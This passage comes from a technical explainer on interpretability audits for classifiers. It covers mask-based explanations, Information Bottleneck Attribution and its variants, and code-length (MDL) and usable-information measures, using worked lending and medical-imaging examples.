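Any mask on an image can create shapes that were not in the photograph, and the classifier may respond to them. The same paper examines this problem and proves that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image, though digital images only approximate that ideal. The researchers also replace what they mask with random noise because, much as in the traffic-light example, a capable inpainter would let the mask drop parts of the image that the classifier uses.

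### Later work and medical images

Applied work has since adopted rate-distortion masks. *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) uses the pixel version on Cervix-AID-Net, which classifies photographs of the cervix as high or low risk. *FLEXtime* (2024) learns a mask over the frequency bands of a time series and interprets the balance between accuracy and sparsity in rate-distortion terms.

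Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 has returned to sets of whole features, with no blending. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses a program called ReX, which estimates how responsible each pixel is for a label and then adds pixels in that order until the label returns. The resulting sets always produce the original label against the chosen background value, which a continuous mask can't guarantee. They are only approximately minimal, though, and the model's confidence in the label is sometimes very low, so a set can keep the decision while losing most of the score. The paper also suggests that the size of these sets indicates how robust a model is to unusual images, at least of the kind that ReX generates. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same definition of a minimal sufficient set to medical images, again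 with a fixed masking value.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) works with superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It accepts a set of superpixels if the classifier's score stays above 90% of the original when the rest of the image is blurred, and if no smaller subset of them meets that threshold. Single images often have several such sets, so the method searches for as many as it can find. This is sensible because someone who sees only one set may assume it is the part the classifier used, when another set elsewhere in the image would have kept the result equally well.

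The recent method most similar to the original is SEAMS, introduced by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. It optimises a continuous mask to keep the squared change in a chosen output small, and it learns the mask's size during the same optimisation, with a penalty on larger masks. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* tests SEAMS on several image networks with ImageNet photographs, and on a private set of images of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. The masks were usually close to all-or-nothing, with a narrow band of intermediate values, and were stable across random starting points.

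Trędowicz and colleagues also found that networks of different designs often relied on different regions of the same image, even when the masks preserved their outputs about equally well. So an auditor can't assume that a mask computed on one model applies to another, even if the two are similarly accurate.

The size of a SEAMS mask understates how much information about the image the classifier receives, because the method fills in discarded pixels using the image itself. It replaces them with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a "distractor", which is a warped, flipped or recoloured version of the original. The blurred copy makes up three-quarters of the mixture at the start of the optimisation. Trędowicz and colleagues include it to preserve the coarse layout of the scene and avoid artefacts. If a mask keeps 10% of a retinal image, the classifier therefore still receives the broad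 shapes and colours of the other 90%.

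## Measuring bits by adding noise inside the network

The size of a mask is a poor guide to how much information it lets through, so *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) penalises the information itself. Its method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), is a noise bottleneck for a single decision. It replaces part of the activity inside a trained image classifier with noise, searches for the mixture of activity and noise that lets through the fewest bits while still producing the decision, and reports how many bits got through at each location in the image.

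### How the method works

The analyst first chooses a layer. The early and middle layers of an image classifier have a grid of locations, with several hundred activations, called channels, at each location. Schulz and colleagues chose the end of the conv3 stage in ResNet-50 and the conv4_1 layer in VGG-16, an older and simpler classifier. Both have 28 by 28 locations and 512 channels, or about 400,000 activations per image.

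Running a sample of images through the network gives the mean and variance of each activation. The bottleneck then replaces every activation R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R. The mixing weight λ works like a mask value in the previous section, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (unchanged). Matching the noise to the activation keeps the values in a range that later layers are used to. The noise is still independent from one activation to the next, so a blocked region does not look like part of any real image.

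For each image, an optimiser adjusts all the weights to minimise

L_CE + βL_I.

The first term, cross-entropy, is low when the network still gives the target class a high probability. The second penalises information, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The weights start at 0.993, which leaves the network almost undisturbed. The optimiser takes ten steps, each with ten noisy copies of the image, so one heatmap takes 100 runs of the network. Blurring the mask during optimisation stops it from breaking up into a grid pattern.

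To draw the heatmap, the analyst adds up the bits from all the channels at each location and enlarges the resulting 28 by 28 map to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the mask, so it can produce a heatmap in a single pass. This approach scored lower on their tests, and they recommend fitting the mask to each image instead.

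### The cost of one activation

The cost of an activation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two bell curves: the distribution of Z for this particular activation, and the distribution of the pure noise. If the activation lies r standard deviations from its mean, the cost in bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)/2 − 1/2] / ln 2.

With r = 1 and λ = 0.5, Z has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, while the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence of Z from the noise is (0.693 + 0.25 − 0.5)/0.693 = 0.64 bits.

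An activation of exactly average strength, r = 0, still contributes 0.46 bits. Z then has the same mean as the noise but a narrower spread, and the divergence depends on both. At r = 2, the activation contributes 1.18 bits.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes the noise level at each location as the score. That is a simplification, because these three activations have the same noise level but different numbers of bits.

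### Why the average cost is an upper bound

The mutual information between the activations and their noisy version is an average over inputs:

I(R;Z) = E_R[D(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z))],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Nobody can compute P(Z), the distribution of Z over all inputs, for a real network. Schulz and colleagues replace it with Q(Z), a Gaussian that has the mean and variance of R and treats all activations as independent. Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm gives

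I(R;Z) = E_R[D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the result. The remaining expression, L_I, is therefore at least as large as the mutual information.

Suppose an activation has a Gaussian distribution across the population and λ is always 0.5. The estimate for that activation averages 0.64 bits. The true mutual information is 0.5 bits by the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, and the omitted term accounts for the other 0.14. Treating activations as independent adds to the overestimate. The estimate for two activations that are copies of each other would be 1.28 bits, although two noisy readings of one value carry only 0.79 bits about it.

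### Why the bound does not cover a single heatmap

An auditor usually looks at one applicant or one scan, and the inequality holds only for the average. For a single activation r, the gap between its score and its true contribution to the mutual information is

D(P(Z|r) ‖ Q(Z)) − D(P(Z|r) ‖ P(Z)) = E[log₂(P(Z)/Q(Z)) | r].

This gap cannot be negative when averaged over all inputs, but it can be negative for a single input if Z tends to land where P(Z) is smaller than Q(Z). In the example, Z has a variance of 0.5 across the population while Q has a variance of 1, so Q assigns too much probability to extreme values. An activation with r = 2 scores 1.18 bits but contributes 1.58 bits. The score is too low for every activation more than 1.33 standard deviations from the mean, which is 18% of them. An auditor would most want the limit to hold for these unusually strong and weak activations.

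The score can also be much too high. A feature that is on for one image in a hundred, and off otherwise, can contribute at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits when it is on. With λ = 0.5, its score would be 18.3 bits.

To use the bound properly, an auditor would average the total KL divergence over a random sample of decisions. This average estimates an upper limit on the information that passes through the bottleneck, but the limit can be very loose. For ResNet-50 at the recommended β, Schulz and colleagues report an average KL divergence of about 0.1 per activation, which adds up to tens of thousands of bits per image, while the label carries at most 10 bits about the photograph. The KL divergence covers everything the mask lets through about the activations, whether or not it affects the label, and counts overlapping features separately.

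### Whether a region that scores zero is unnecessary

Schulz and colleagues claim their method guarantees that regions with a score of zero are not necessary for the decision. For a single image, this claim has better support than the bound provides. An activation contributes zero bits only if its λ is zero, in which case the network receives only noise there. If the network still makes the same decision, it did not need that activation. An auditor can confirm this by running the network repeatedly with fresh noise and counting how often the decision stays the same. This is the test for a δ-sufficient set, applied to activations instead of input features.

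In practice the weights get close to zero without reaching it, so some information can still get through. With λ = 0.1, an activation of typical strength (r = 1) adds 0.022 bits to the measurement. The total over 512 channels is 11 bits at one location, enough in principle to distinguish 2,000 possibilities. The heatmap spreads those bits over the 64 pixels that the location covers, and the resulting 0.18 bits per pixel looks nearly blank on a scale that runs to 3. Setting the low weights to exactly zero and running the network again would show whether the decision depends on this remaining information.

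The guarantee also applies to activations, not pixels. Each location in VGG-16's conv4_1 responds to a square of 60 by 60 pixels, its receptive field, but covers about 8 by 8 pixels in the heatmap. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap so much that each pixel away from the edges affects around 50 locations. A small mark on a scan may therefore affect the classifier through surrounding locations even if the location over it scores zero. Only an experiment that changes the pixels can rule this out.

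A region that scores zero is unnecessary for the decision, but Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still use information from it when no noise is added. In the lending rule, applicant 11111 meets both conditions for approval. A mask that passes only x1 and x2 would keep the approval, and so would one that passes only x3, x4 and x5. Either group can therefore score zero, although the applicant would be refused if both groups changed to zeros. Photographs that show several objects of the same class have the same redundancy, so the method may discard some of the evidence.

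A region can score zero because it was evidence against the decision. Blocking such a region reduces the information passed on and raises the probability of the target class, and the masks are optimised for both. On ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 76% without the bottleneck to 98% with masks fitted at β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer. For about a fifth of the images, the masks produced a correct label that the unmodified network had not given. An auditor should set the target to the decision the model actually made. Even then, a heatmap for a refused loan would leave out the evidence in the applicant's favour.

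### How the number of bits depends on β and the layer

Schulz and colleagues describe the bit as an absolute unit that allows comparisons between models, inputs and regions. But the number of bits depends on the penalty β. When they raised β from 1/k to 100/k on ResNet-50, the average number of bits fell by a factor of 13, and accuracy dropped from 100% to 43%. At 1,000/k the optimiser discarded everything, and the probability of the correct class fell to zero.

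Two heatmaps made with the same β may therefore preserve their decisions to different degrees. A fairer comparison would require the decision to stay the same in a fixed share of noise draws, say 95%, and report the smallest number of bits that achieves this for each case.

The choice of layer matters as much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, applied IBA to successive layers of VGG-16 for a photograph of a broom. As they moved from conv4_1 towards the input, the broom gradually disappeared from the heatmap and the information spread evenly over the image. They attribute this to the Gaussian reference distribution Q, which fits deep layers reasonably well but early ones badly. The information penalty on early activations is then so exaggerated that the optimiser removes useful ones. But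 deep layers have coarser grids, so their heatmaps have to be enlarged more.

### Results on standard tests

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other heatmap methods. In their degradation test, they replaced tiles of each image with a constant value, once starting with the highest-scoring tiles and once with the lowest-scoring. The result is the area between the two curves of the classifier's output, so a good ranking gives a high number. In the bounding-box test, they measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object, using 11,849 photographs.

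| Test | Network | IBA (β = 10/k) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation, 8 by 8 tiles | ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| Degradation, 14 by 14 tiles | ResNet-50 | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| Degradation, 8 by 8 tiles | VGG-16 | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Degradation, 14 by 14 tiles | VGG-16 | 0.585 | 0.576 |
| Bounding box | ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| Bounding box | VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 |

The differences in the degradation test are small, and the comparison somewhat favours IBA because the researchers chose its settings to maximise this score but ran the other methods with their authors' recommended settings. IBA's lead in the bounding-box test is much larger, but that test rewards a heatmap for covering the object, even if the classifier relied on something else. The researchers warn that a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, in which case an accurate heatmap would score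 badly.

A third test checks whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the last layer alone lowered the average similarity by about 0.4, on a scale where identical images score 1. Heatmaps from two established methods, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), stayed similar even when much of the network had random weights.

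*AttributionLab* (2023) tested IBA and two other methods in a controlled setting where the relevant features were known in advance. IBA was the most faithful of the three at identifying features that supported the output, but none of them could identify features that counted against it.

These results support IBA as a way of ranking regions, but they are not evidence that its bit values are correct, because doubling all the scores would not change any result in the table or the randomisation result.

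### Working back to the pixels

Zhang and colleagues designed InputIBA to produce a mask at the full resolution of the input. It avoids enlarging a coarse grid, which only makes sense for networks whose layers preserve the layout of the image. The method has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer, where the Gaussian reference is most reasonable.
2. Find a mask g on the pixels, together with suitable noise, that produces the same distribution of activations at the deep layer. A generator learns this mask by competing against a second network, which tries to tell the two distributions apart.
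3. Fit a final mask m on the pixels, using the result of the second step to define the reference distribution.

For a pixel that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the cost in the third step is

ln[(1 − gm)/(1 − m)] + (1 − m)²/[2(1 − gm)²] + r²(m − gm)²/[2(1 − gm)²] − 1/2,

divided by ln 2 to give bits. If g is 0, this is the same as the original formula, so a pixel with r = 1 and m = 0.5 costs 0.64 bits. If g is 0.5 the cost drops to 0.26 bits, and if g is 1 it is zero.

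The formula therefore assigns zero bits to the pixels that matter most to the deep layer. This helps the optimiser keep them, but a low bit count no longer indicates an unimportant pixel, so InputIBA presents the final mask, with values from 0 to 1, as its explanation. The upper bound also no longer holds, because deriving it requires a single reference distribution for all inputs, and here the reference contains the value of the pixel being measured. InputIBA is better thought of as a way of finding important pixels than as a measurement in bits.

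InputIBA identifies important pixels well by the usual tests. In a test that adds or removes pixels in order of their scores, it outperformed the other methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In another, the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from a set of small images, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. IBA and InputIBA did well but came slightly behind two methods with smoother heatmaps, and smoothing InputIBA's heatmaps closed the gap.

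Zhang and colleagues also scored how tightly each heatmap fits the object's box. InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA scored 0.356. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421, higher than IBA, even though its heatmaps hardly depend on the network's trained weights. A good fit to the object is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap explains the decision.

One explanation took 24 seconds on a graphics card. Because InputIBA does not assume an image-like layout, it also worked on a classifier of film reviews, where ordinary IBA gave nearly every word a high score. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied noise bottlenecks to transformer language models.

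### Medical images

Medical researchers soon adopted IBA, since a doctor may want to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) applied it to models of chest disease. In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) used it on a classifier that detects Covid-19 in lung CT scans. Four physicians compared its heatmaps for 30 scans with those of Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method. They preferred IBA in most cases and judged that it usually located the lesions satisfactorily. Demir and colleagues add that IBA tends to mark too small an area, as one would expect from a method that keeps only the least information needed for the prediction.

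The physicians' verdict is about the location of the lesions and is weak evidence of how the classifier reached its decisions. The classifier was right for 73.9% of the test scans. In the full collection, 856 of the 1,110 scans came from patients with Covid-19, so a program that called every scan positive would be right about 77% of the time. The researchers also removed everything outside the lungs from the heatmaps before the comparison. This makes the pictures cleaner, but it would hide a classifier's reliance on a label or scanner mark at the edge of the image, which is one of the main things an auditor needs to find.

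No method was best on both collections of blood-cancer images. In *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) compared IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and LRP on models that diagnose subtypes of leukaemia from many images of a patient's blood cells. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the models. Grad-CAM identified the important pixels best in one collection, and LRP and IBA did best in the other.

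Sadafi and colleagues also tried InputIBA's bottleneck at every convolutional layer and kept the one that gave the best signal. This is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but in an audit it would let the auditor pick the layer with the most convincing heatmap. The auditor should choose the layer before looking at any heatmaps.

### Different layers, different explanations

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the choice of layer can change what an explanation shows. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, they ran IBA at several layers of a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier. For one photograph, the heatmap from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while those from two deeper layers highlighted the top and the bottom of some wheels. Heatmaps from layers further apart differed more. When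 they counted which layer gave the best explanation for each image, no layer dominated.

Hong and colleagues' method, CoIBA, applies one mask to all the chosen layers at once and limits the total information that passes through them. They claim this guarantees that whatever the mask discards is unnecessary in every one of those layers. This claim extends the original one and has the same weaknesses. The bound is still an average over inputs, and the model may still use the blocked evidence when no noise is added. CoIBA removes the temptation to choose a favourable layer, but it hides differences between layers, so an auditor should also look at a few of the separate heatmaps.

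### Explanations for mismatched images and text

Much of the other recent work concerns models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. This task has no class label to preserve, so *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, a version of IBA that preserves the match between the image and its text.

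*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists four problems with this family of methods. Random noise makes the results vary from run to run. The choice of β can change the explanation entirely. A divergence cannot be negative, so the scores cannot show evidence against a match. The scores also do not directly measure how much each feature contributes to the match.

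Their alternative, NIB, scales all the activations in a layer by the same number and shrinks the noise to zero, which makes the results repeatable. However, without noise the number of bits is no longer finite. NIB's scores may rank features well, but they don't measure how many bits the model received from the input.

Zhu and colleagues report average improvements of 9% for images and 59% for text over earlier methods. A later comparison in *TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) was less favourable to NIB. It measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with the objects described by captions in RefCOCO, a collection of annotated photographs. The overlap was 12.0% for NIB and 14.2% for the older M2IB, although NIB did better on some other measures.

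Huang and colleagues also identified a problem they call forced explanations. If a caption describes something that is not in the photograph, the optimiser still searches for the regions that best preserve whatever match the model finds, and these regions appear in the heatmap as evidence. They trace this to an objective that treats every image-text pair as equally reliable. Their method, TIB, learns to estimate how uncertain each match is and puts less weight on preserving the uncertain ones.

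TIB raised the overlap from M2IB's 14.2% to 16.3% with correct captions, and from 8.7% to 11.8% with deliberately corrupted ones. When the researchers reversed the uncertainty estimates, so that unreliable pairs counted most, performance fell more than twice as much on corrupted captions as on correct ones. This suggests that the estimates separate good matches from bad ones. Even with correct captions the overlap is low, so most of the area covered by the heatmap or the object is covered by only one of them.

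Forced explanations are a risk for ordinary classifiers as well, because IBA will produce a heatmap for any target class the analyst specifies. An auditor can check for this by running IBA on a decision the model did not make. If the heatmap for an approval looks as convincing as the one for the actual refusal, and preserves its target with a similar number of bits, the refusal heatmap is weak evidence of why the model refused.

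## Measuring dependence over many decisions by code length

A noise bottleneck requires access to the inside of a network, and its heatmap covers only one decision. An auditor who has only a lender's record of each application and its decision can still measure how much a feature helps to predict the lender's decisions in general. This measure is the number of bits by which knowing the feature shortens the code needed to transmit the whole list of decisions.

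### Two-part and sequential codes

In the two-part code that Grünwald describes, the sender transmits a hypothesis before the data. For the lending rule, the hypothesis can be a 32-bit table of the decision for each of the 32 possible applicants. If the receiver already has the applications, the decisions then take no more bits, however many there are.

A neural network is much harder to transmit than this table, because it may have millions of weights. Sequential coding, also called prequential or online coding, avoids sending the weights by having the receiver repeat the training. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and they agree in advance on a learning procedure, including the random seed. The sender transmits the first block of decisions with a code that treats every outcome as equally likely. Both sides then train the same predictor on that block, and the sender uses the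 predictor's probabilities to encode the next block. After each block, they retrain on all the decisions sent so far, and they continue until the end of the list.

A decision to which the predictor gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, known as its log loss. With K possible decisions, and blocks that end after t₁, t₂, …, t_S decisions, the code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ pₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

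where s runs from 1 to S − 1, pₛ is the predictor trained on the first tₛ decisions, and i runs over the block that follows them.

A small example is the lender from the first section that approves whenever x1 is 1. If the lender has approved k of the n applicants so far with a given value of x1, the predictor estimates the chance of approval for the next applicant with that value as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Half of the applicants in each block have x1 = 1.

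| Block | Decisions | Probability of each actual decision, given x1 | Bits with x1 | Bits without x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5/6 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 9/10 | 2.4 | 16 |
| Total | 32 | | 10.2 | 32 |

Knowing x1 shortens the code by 21.8 bits, or 0.68 bits per decision. This is 0.32 bits less than the full bit that x1 provides by determining each decision, because the rule has to be learned from examples. As the list grows, the saving per decision approaches 1 bit.

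The order of the list also matters. In the order above, the first 16 decisions take 7.76 bits with x1 and 16 without, a saving of 8.24. If the same 16 are sorted so that the eight approvals come first, the predictor with x1 has no examples of x1 = 0 when the refusals begin, so it gives them even odds and the total rises to 13.05 bits. Without x1, the predictor gives each refusal a probability of 1/10 after the eight approvals, and the total is 31.63 bits. The apparent saving is now 18.58 bits, more than one bit per yes/no decision. Records sorted by date or by branch can produce a milder version of this error, so an auditor should repeat the calculation on several shuffles of the list and report the spread.

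### An audit by code length

The list has to contain the model's own decisions, not the true outcomes. If an auditor encoded whether each borrower repaid, the saving would measure how well the feature predicts repayment, and the lender's model may not use it that way. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of applications, with the inputs exactly as the model received them and the decision it made on each.
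2. Choose the predictor, the block sizes and the shuffles before looking at any results.
3. Calculate the code length without the feature and again with it, using the same shuffles.
4. Report the saving per decision, its spread, and which other features the predictor had in both runs.

The number of bits a feature saves depends on which other features the predictor already has. Under the five-feature lending rule, x1 on its own saves 0.162 bits per decision. If the predictor already has x2 to x5, it needs x1 only when x2 is 1 and x3, x4 and x5 are not all 1, which is the case for 1/2 × 7/8 = 0.4375 of applicants. For these applicants, both outcomes are equally likely until the predictor has x1, which determines the decision. So x1 saves one bit for each of them, or an average of 0.4375 bits per decision across all applicants. Over 1,000 decisions, x1 saves 162 bits on its own and 438 bits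 when added to the other features. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which comparison was used to interpret either one.

Neither figure is a feature's share of the total saving, because neither set of figures adds up to it. All five features together save 0.928 bits, but their savings add up to 0.41 bits when each is used alone and 1.44 bits when each is added last, after the other four.

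The second comparison can miss a feature that the program reads if the records also contain a copy of it. Suppose they contain x6, the exact copy of x1 from the discussion of replacement distributions. On its own, x6 saves 0.162 bits even if the program never reads it. Given all the other features, neither x1 nor x6 saves anything, because each makes the other redundant. A saving of zero given the other features therefore doesn't show that the program ignores a feature. If a feature saves a lot on its own but nothing given the rest, other columns contain the same information, and the auditor has to change the inputs and rerun the model to find out which column it reads.

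### The cost of learning

The figures of 162 and 438 bits assume a predictor that uses the exact approval rates. A real predictor has to learn them, which lengthens both codes. The two increases don't cancel, because a predictor with more features usually has more to learn.

Suppose the counting predictor keeps a separate count for every combination of features and updates after each decision. If all combinations are equally common, encoding 1,000 decisions takes about 510 bits with x2 to x5, which need 16 counts, and about 160 bits when x1 is added, which raises the number of counts to 32. Adding x1 therefore saves 350 bits instead of 438. On its own, x1 needs only two counts and saves 158 bits instead of 162. The number of extra bits used while learning the counts grows slowly, so with 100,000 decisions, adding x1 to the other features saves 0.435 bits per decision, close to the true 0.4375.

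With a shorter list, the auditor can replace the feature with a randomly shuffled copy instead of deleting it. The predictor then has 32 counts to learn in both runs, and the saving over 1,000 decisions is about 398 bits.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that leaves learning costs out. The analyst states a family of predictors V. The V-entropy H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve without the input, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve with the input. Usable information is the difference:

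I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must include predictors that ignore the input, so that any prediction made with X can also be made without it. Then usable information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. To estimate usable information, an analyst trains one predictor with the input and one without, and compares their average log losses on decisions held back from training. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error, which is tighter for simpler families.

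Their motivating example is an encrypted message. Encryption doesn't change the mutual information between the message and its subject, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a realistic reader can no longer use that information. Decrypting the message makes the information usable again, whereas no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks, where a layer may contain a lot of information about a label in a form too nonlinear for a given predictor to use.

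Logistic regression adds up a weighted score for each feature, so even with all five features it can do no better than even odds on the lender who approves when the number of 1s is odd. An auditor who relied on it would wrongly report that the decisions depend on nothing in the application.

Xu and colleagues found a practical case in research on fairness. Earlier methods had trained networks to represent people's records so that a second network couldn't recover a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. On three standard data sets, the representations usually concealed the attribute well from the type of network they were trained against, but other types extracted more. A lender's claim that its features contain no usable information about race would therefore apply only to the predictors the lender tried.

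### Why the saving is not a bound

However good the predictor, the average code length can't be lower than the entropy of the decisions given the inputs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, write this as

E[L(y|x)] ≥ H(y|x).

A code length is therefore, on average, an upper bound on the number of bits the decisions require, and a better predictor might need fewer. The bound can be very loose. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) compress the internal activations of language models and report that the rates of such codes are often orders of magnitude above the entropy because of the predictor's limitations.

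The saving is the difference between two upper bounds on entropy. Suppose the code length without the feature exceeds the true entropy by a bits per decision, and the code length with the feature exceeds the true entropy given the feature by b. The saving is then the true information plus a − b. Neither a nor b can be negative on average, but a − b can be, so the saving may be too high or too low.

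Both errors occur when an auditor applies logistic regression to the odd-number lender. Given the other four features, x1 provides one full bit of information about the decision, but the saving measured with logistic regression is zero. If the auditor adds a column that records whether the number of 1s is odd, the measured saving from that column is one bit, even though the five features already determine it. A debt-to-income ratio can have the same effect in real records that already contain debt and income.

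When the baseline uses no features, the auditor can calculate H(Y) from the approval rate, so a is practically zero. Subtracting the code length with the feature from H(Y) then gives, on average, a lower bound on the mutual information, before allowing for sampling error. This doesn't work when the comparison is conditioned on the other features, because the baseline then also has to come from an imperfect predictor.

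Enlarging the family of predictors doesn't tell us whether the estimate is too high or too low. Both V-entropies fall or stay the same as the family grows, so their difference can rise or fall. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that usable information is usually lower than mutual information, but it can be higher if the family can't express the approval rate. For example, if a lender approves half of all applicants and predictors may only assign probabilities of 1% or 99%, encoding each decision takes 3.33 bits without any features and 0.01 bits with a feature that determines the decision. The saving is 3.3 bits, although the entropy of the decision is 1 bit. The saving is guaranteed not to exceed the entropy only when the baseline predictor gives the true approval rate.

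### Scores for single decisions

An average saving can be broken down into one score per decision. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the pointwise usable information of an example as

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g(y) + log₂ g′(y|x),

where g is the best predictor in the family without the input and g′ is the best one with it. Calculating PVI requires two predictors fitted to a whole population, unlike a ratio of a language model's own probabilities for a single prompt.

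The two comparisons from the audit procedure can also give different scores for an individual applicant. For applicant A (11000), who gets the loan, x1 scores 0.71 bits on its own and 1 bit given the other features. For applicant B (00000), who is refused, x1 scores 0.42 bits on its own but 0 bits given the others, because with x2 to x5 all at 0 the lender would refuse B whatever x1 was. Scores can also be negative. For a refused applicant whose x1 is 1, x1 scores −0.58 bits on its own.

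When Ethayarajh and colleagues scored a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, some of the lowest PVI scores belonged to sentences they judged to be mislabelled. But the scores depended on the predictor. Scores from different language models had correlations above 0.80 on a collection with plenty of usable information, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar collection, which has less. An auditor should be cautious about explaining a single refusal with a PVI score when the feature saves few bits overall.

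The same paper gives an example of conditioning on another variable. For posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text gave the language model BERT 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. Keeping only 50 potentially offensive words left 0.490 bits. To find out whether these words merely indicated negative sentiment, the researchers trained one predictor on a sentiment label and another on the sentiment label plus the words. The words added 0.482 bits, almost as much as they provided alone. Subtracting the separate figures for words and sentiment wouldn't have answered the question, because the difference can be negative.

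### Encoding a data set's labels

Most published work encodes something other than a model's decisions. For example, *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) encodes a data set's labels to test whether an extra piece of input, or an ability such as breaking a question into parts, makes the labels easier to predict.

They shuffled the examples and divided them into nine blocks. The first contained 64 examples, and each later block multiplied the total number of examples by the same factor. At each stage they set aside 10% of the examples sent so far to choose the training settings. They repeated the analysis with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard error. To make the result less dependent on one type of model, they trained ten models for several of the text collections and encoded each block with the one that gave the shortest code, adding log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to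 identify it.

The first test used computer-generated pictures with questions such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. Giving the model the numbers of cubes and spheres shortened the code, as expected. The picture already determines both numbers, so they add no information in Shannon's sense. The code is shorter only because the numbers make the answer easier to learn.

On ordinary text, Perez and colleagues found that word order matters more than some earlier studies had claimed. In MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the code for the labels took about 75% of its baseline length with the words in random order and 50% with them in their original order. In a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative, they also hid either about 530 words associated with men or a similar number associated with women. Hiding the male words lengthened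 the code more, although the female words were more frequent (2.7% of words against 2.2%). This result describes the labels, and a model trained on them might not learn the same bias. An auditor could check by encoding the model's decisions instead.

The researchers warn that an absolute code length depends on the learning procedure, so they compare only lengths obtained with the same procedure. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the length also depends on the order of the examples, which makes it unsuitable for measuring a data set's difficulty. Averaging over random orders reduces this problem for an audit, where only the reduction in code length matters.

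### Encoding what a hidden layer contains

Voita and Titov encode a property of the input, such as each word's part of speech, for a receiver who has the activations of one layer of the network. Researchers had usually measured how much the activations reveal about such a property by the accuracy of a small classifier, called a probe, trained on them. Accuracy can mislead because a large enough probe can memorise the answers.

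To demonstrate this, they compared real part-of-speech tags with a control task that assigns each distinct word an arbitrary tag. They used ELMo, an older language model, and a training set of 950,028 words. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the sequential code was longer for the arbitrary tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), because the probe needed many more examples to learn the arbitrary tags. Of the ten versions of the probe they tested, eight were more accurate on the arbitrary tags, but none gave those tags a shorter code.

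They also used a variational code, a kind of two-part code whose length includes the probe's weights, which it transmits less precisely where precision matters little. For the same layer, it gave 267,000 and 163,000 bits. The agreement is encouraging, though Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes performed much worse than sequential ones on images.

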